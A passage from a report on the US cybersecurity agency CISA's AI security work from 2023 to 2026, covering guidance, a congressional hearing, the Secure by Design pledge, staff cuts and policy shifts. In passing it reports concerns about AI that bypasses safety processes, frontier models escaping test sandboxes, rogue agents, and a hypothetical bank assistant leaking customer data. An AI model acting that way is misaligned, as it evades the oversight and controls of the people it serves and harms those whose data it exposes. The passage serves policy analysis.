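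Guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines, came out on 3 December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) names nine agencies, the seven from April 2024 plus one each from Germany and the Netherlands. The Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, has a page on the guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which mentions models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. A security failure in operational technology could injure people, so the line between security and safety in the 2023 guidelines is harder to maintain there.

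On 1 May 2026, the agencies published guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. CISA (2026) advised organisations not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Six of the seven agencies that signed the April 2024 guidance also signed this one, but the FBI did not.

On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) finally gave a detailed answer to Lai and Spring's request for AI bills of materials. It published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, on the grounds that "AI systems are also software systems". CISA issued the guidance with partners from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the European Union. It is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes. On 29 July, CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries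 published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). This document replaced a 2021 American version and applies to all software, including AI, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

In October 2026 CISA and the NSA again addressed AI developers directly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 16 October that they had led guidance urging developers of the most advanced models to strengthen the sandboxes in which they test them. The 2023 guidelines had recommended sandboxes to contain malicious code in a downloaded file, but the new concern was that a model might escape during a test. Four days later, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) covered ten practices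 from NIST, CISA and the NSA for handling incidents in which an agent goes wrong. Both sets of advice are voluntary.

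## How did industry respond, and did the agenda outlast Easterly?

Companies mostly praised CISA's advice on AI, though some found the agency hard to work with. CISA has kept publishing similar advice since Easterly left in January 2025, but with far fewer staff and less influence in Washington.

### What companies told Swalwell

On 5 May 2023, Miller and other reporters met Representative Eric Swalwell of California in his Washington office. Swalwell was the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. He said he had heard a "common theme" from company leaders at the RSA conference in April: "just frustration over JCDC or not knowing exactly what it does". He was drafting a bill to set out the JCDC's purpose, who could join and how.

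The item ran the following Monday in a newsletter that Sakellariadis wrote with help from Miller. It mistakenly placed Swalwell on the Armed Services Committee. It mentions "Maggie" in the third person, so she was at the interview but probably did not write it.

Miller did write the next item, which is more favourable to the JCDC. Valerie Cofield, CISA's chief strategy officer, said the agency had warned 93 organisations about a serious flaw in their Microsoft Exchange email servers and then saw a "30 percent uptick" in patching. The item called the flaw Log4Shell, but that is the Log4j flaw of 2021, and the Exchange flaw was ProxyNotShell. Cofield also described an "outgrowth of the JCDC" in which private researchers tell CISA about coming ransomware attacks and CISA warns the targets. CISA had sent 150 of these warnings so far that year, 40 of them abroad. Cofield said one European city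 had patched its systems in time after a warning, but she gave no count of attacks prevented.

The complaint is consistent with the results. A school can benefit from a warning without having heard of the JCDC, but a company deciding whether to share confidential information needs to know who will see it and how they will use it.

### The December 2023 hearing

Swalwell's subcommittee held a hearing on CISA's role in securing AI on 12 December 2023. Tech Policy Press published a transcript, *House Hearing on DHS and CISA Role in Securing AI*, by Gabby Miller (2023), who is not the Politico reporter Maggie Miller. Chairman Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, said that "at its core, AI is software" and that CISA should fit AI into its existing work. Swalwell agreed and urged colleagues to reject any cut to CISA's budget. All four witnesses worked for companies that sold technology or security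 services, so none represented the clinics and school districts that buy them.

Ian Swanson, chief executive of the AI security company Protect AI, asked for the most. He told the members that many organisations had adopted AI much as someone might eat a cake without knowing who baked it or what was in it. He doubted that any business or agency could list all the models it used, the data they processed and the people who worked on them. He feared an AI version of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal departments by hiding malicious code in updates to a widely used network management product.

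Swanson supported CISA's three secure by design principles but wanted more detail on how to apply them to AI. Swanson (2023), in *Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, made three requests:

1. CISA should work with NIST and other agencies on a standard "machine learning bill of materials". Ordinary software bills, he argued, did not adequately cover a model's data, algorithms and training.
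2. The government should invest in protecting open-source AI software, which anyone can use and modify. He cited a finding that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big data systems used open-source code. He wanted CISA and its parent department to make other federal agencies follow standard security practices for such software. He also wanted Congress to expand a bill on bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws, so that it covered all AI and not only the foundation models the Defense Department used.
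3. Officials should keep consulting start-ups, so that large companies did not dominate the discussion.

He also said that makers and users of AI "should be required to see, know, and manage their AI risk". Protect AI would have gained customers from such a requirement. But he had a point about the bill of materials. In the earlier referral-letter example, a clinic might learn from an ordinary SBOM which model the program contains, but not what data was used to train it. The G7 working group's list for AI came nearly two and a half years later.

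Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM Consulting wanted CISA to speed up what it was already doing "rather than reinventing the wheel". She wanted the agency to carry out its roadmap, improve its inventory of where it used AI, and pass on warnings through the groups that banks, power companies and other sectors already used to share information about threats. Like Swanson, she said companies needed guidance on putting the published principles into practice. She expected fixing the flaws red teams found in AI systems to be one of the biggest challenges.

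Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara was the most worried about duplication. He told CISA not to build its own AI testbeds or write its own risk framework, since the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and NIST were responsible for that work. A company that makes equipment for the electric grid already deals with an Energy Department office on cybersecurity, and he did not want CISA to add a second set of demands. He did want help with old equipment, because Hitachi's railcars stay in use for decades and an operator may have to protect several generations of technology at once.

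Alex Stamos of SentinelOne, a former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo, praised Congress for creating a "defense-only, non-regulatory agency". He wanted companies to report attacks mainly to CISA. He complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had made public companies disclose breaches while they were still fighting them, and that extortionists now threatened to report their victims to the SEC. He also warned Congress not to assume that it could control AI through a handful of American companies, because his students at Stanford were building models.

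Stamos thought that small groups of people might soon supervise AI agents that attacked and defended on their own. In November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used its Claude coding tool to run most of an espionage campaign, according to a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *The US has been cutting cyber defenses as AI boosts attacks*.

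Swanson and O'Neill were closer on new standards than they sounded, since Swanson wanted NIST to help write the ones he proposed. The witnesses disagreed more about whether rules should be mandatory. Swanson wanted to impose duties on everyone who made or used AI, while Stamos valued CISA because it did not regulate.

### The pledge and the playbook

CISA chose promises. On 8 May 2024, it launched its Secure by Design Pledge at the RSA conference with 68 companies. Each promised to try, within a year, to make measurable progress on seven goals:

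- getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication;
- reducing the use of default passwords;
- cutting at least one whole class of flaw, such as memory-safety errors;
- getting more customers to install security patches;
- publishing a policy that lets outside researchers test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit;
- publishing accurate and timely CVE records;
- helping customers find evidence of intrusions, for example by giving them better logs.

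The pledge's first signers included Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft, all of which develop AI. More than 250 companies had signed by the time Easterly left. But the pledge covered business software and cloud services, so the clinic's router from the April 2023 example was outside its scope. None of the seven goals was specific to AI, so a company could meet them all and do nothing about prompt injection or corrupted training data.

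The pledge's effect is hard to assess because signers picked their own measures and reported their own progress. In May 2024, Amazon Web Services began requiring multi-factor authentication for the most powerful login on some customers' accounts, but it had announced that plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge. Ivanti, which makes remote-access software, was another early signer, and in January 2025 attackers were exploiting a new flaw in its products. Nobody promised perfect software, so one flaw does not show that Ivanti broke its promise, but it does show that a buyer can infer little from a signature.

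CISA's second voluntary project, the JCDC's playbook for sharing information about threats to AI systems, was more specific to AI. CISA published it on 14 January 2025, six days before Easterly left. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Codebook* (2025). Much of the playbook came from two exercises in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco, which simulated an attack on financial services.

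The playbook has one checklist for reporting an attack in progress and another for reporting a new vulnerability. Suppose a bank's security analyst notices that its AI assistant has started sending customer details to an unfamiliar address. She can use the first checklist to give CISA the facts that other banks need to look for the same thing. The playbook also partly addressed the complaint Swalwell had heard, because it gave companies written instructions for at least one thing the JCDC did.

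There is a good case for voluntary sharing. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and see that they would use the information as expected. A legal duty can't create that kind of trust, and may damage it. Stamos described a breach in which four law firms joined every call, which discouraged openness. Voluntary work can also survive a change of government, at least in principle. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, said the company would keep sharing information even if the new administration dismantled the programme.

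Voluntary measures are probably good enough for sharing information, since a bank that shares a warning can expect useful warnings in return. But they are probably too weak to change how companies build products, because signing the pledge does not change the incentives that Easterly had blamed for unsafe software.

### The cuts, and the administration's defence

CISA had about 3,400 employees when Easterly left. By June 2025 about a third had gone, many through buyouts, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). Those who left included Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led secure by design and resigned in April 2025. The agency's chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, also left that year, and a year later CISA had not replaced her. CISA also moved its AI roadmap to its website's archive, but the roadmap covered only 2023 and 2024, so that alone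 is weak evidence that the agency dropped the agenda.

In September 2025, Miller reported for Politico Pro that state and local officials were banding together to handle cyber threats because of federal cuts. A post she shared on Bluesky included a line from the story, "We're a little bit more on our own". In August she had reported that hackers had breached at least seven federal agencies through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. No 2026 story on CISA under her byline has turned up. In *Rewriting the rules of cyber defense*, Cilluffo noted that Aaron Mak, Dana Nickel and John Sakellariadis wrote Politico's report on White House meetings with technology companies about AI and cybersecurity.

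The administration argued that the cuts restored CISA's focus. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the agency laid off more staff. Tricia McLaughlin, a Homeland Security official, told reporters that CISA had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering" under Biden, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). An anonymous senior official blamed "mission drift" and told the Washington Post that some of the government's progress had to stay secret. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said the agency was "steadfastly fulfilling its core mission".

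Some evidence supports McCarthy's claim. CISA kept warning companies about attacks during the shutdown and has since issued guidance on AI in industrial equipment, AI agents and bills of materials. Some experts had also doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts. But in November 2025 its acting director wrote in an internal memo that the agency was "hampered by an approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas". In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, Trump's Secretary of Homeland Security, told lawmakers he wanted about 600 more staff, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*. That makes it hard to believe that the cuts only removed distractions.

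CISA lost staff, and its work suffered too, including its efforts to promote secure software, according to *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts* (Whittaker, 2026). Some election technology companies stopped sharing sensitive information with CISA, partly because they feared that somebody might use it against them, according to a Votebeat report quoted in ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*. The JCDC cannot work without the kind of trust Wenger described, which takes years to build.

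### A smaller part in AI policy

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that other federal agencies got early access but CISA did not. The White House had meanwhile proposed cutting as much as $707 million from CISA's next budget. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* quoted an industry source who described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". It also reported that CISA now planned to hire more than 300 people.

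President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June. It made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of advanced models, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Developers can choose to submit a model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump feared that would slow innovation. The order also created a clearinghouse where AI developers and infrastructure operators can work together to find and patch flaws. Under a May draft, the Treasury would have set up the clearinghouse with help from CISA and others, although warning people about exploitable flaws had been one of CISA's main jobs.

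The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, noted that a developer could apparently release a model even if the testers objected. The pledge had a similar weakness, though developers had other reasons to be careful. That same month, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models, which showed that the federal government could give orders about AI, though not through CISA.

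By autumn, CISA seemed to have even less of a role. In October, Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the administration's new AI security project. A month later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may have contributed in private. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported that on 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators to share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA had spent years on that problem through the JCDC.

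CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly. Starks reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026) that Andersen, the acting director, had won praise for his leadership. Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir. Geller reported in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026) that LoSapio gave only general answers about how he would rebuild the agency at his confirmation hearing on 19 November.

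### Easterly after office

In October 2025, Easterly argued that AI could end today's kind of cybersecurity. Her argument starts from the view, set out in her Foreign Affairs essay that month, that cybersecurity is mainly a problem of software quality. Attackers usually get in through flaws, many of them types that programmers have known how to avoid for decades. If AI can find and fix such flaws cheaply, in both old and new code, customers will need much less of the protection they now buy separately. Friedman reported that she also discussed the idea at an event on security by design and referred back to CISA's 2023 roadmap.

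This argument is attractive because it addresses the incentive problem she described in 2023. If AI lets the careful company in the earlier example ship in April instead of September, it loses far fewer sales by being careful. But a repair helps a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and a surge in newly found flaws could overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. The Commerce Department's inspector general has already found a backlog of 27,000 unprocessed flaws, according to CyberScoop. Attackers can also use the same kinds of models to find flaws in products already in use. Easterly's case is therefore stronger for new software than for the old systems that many hospitals and water utilities depend on.

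Easterly did not expect the market to manage this alone, and in May 2026 she called for the government to empower CISA to work with AI companies, software suppliers, infrastructure operators and allies to "urgently find and fix the most consequential vulnerabilities" before adversaries used them. The following month, White House officials were considering whether to let CISA scan federal agencies' networks with Mythos, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). Those scans would have been useful but would not have covered the privately owned infrastructure that Easterly also had in mind.

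An August report proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading the protection of models and data centres, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The designation would give CISA a formal claim to much of the work Easterly wanted it to do. It would also give CISA another sector to protect at a time when the agency had scaled back its help to the existing ones, as McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*
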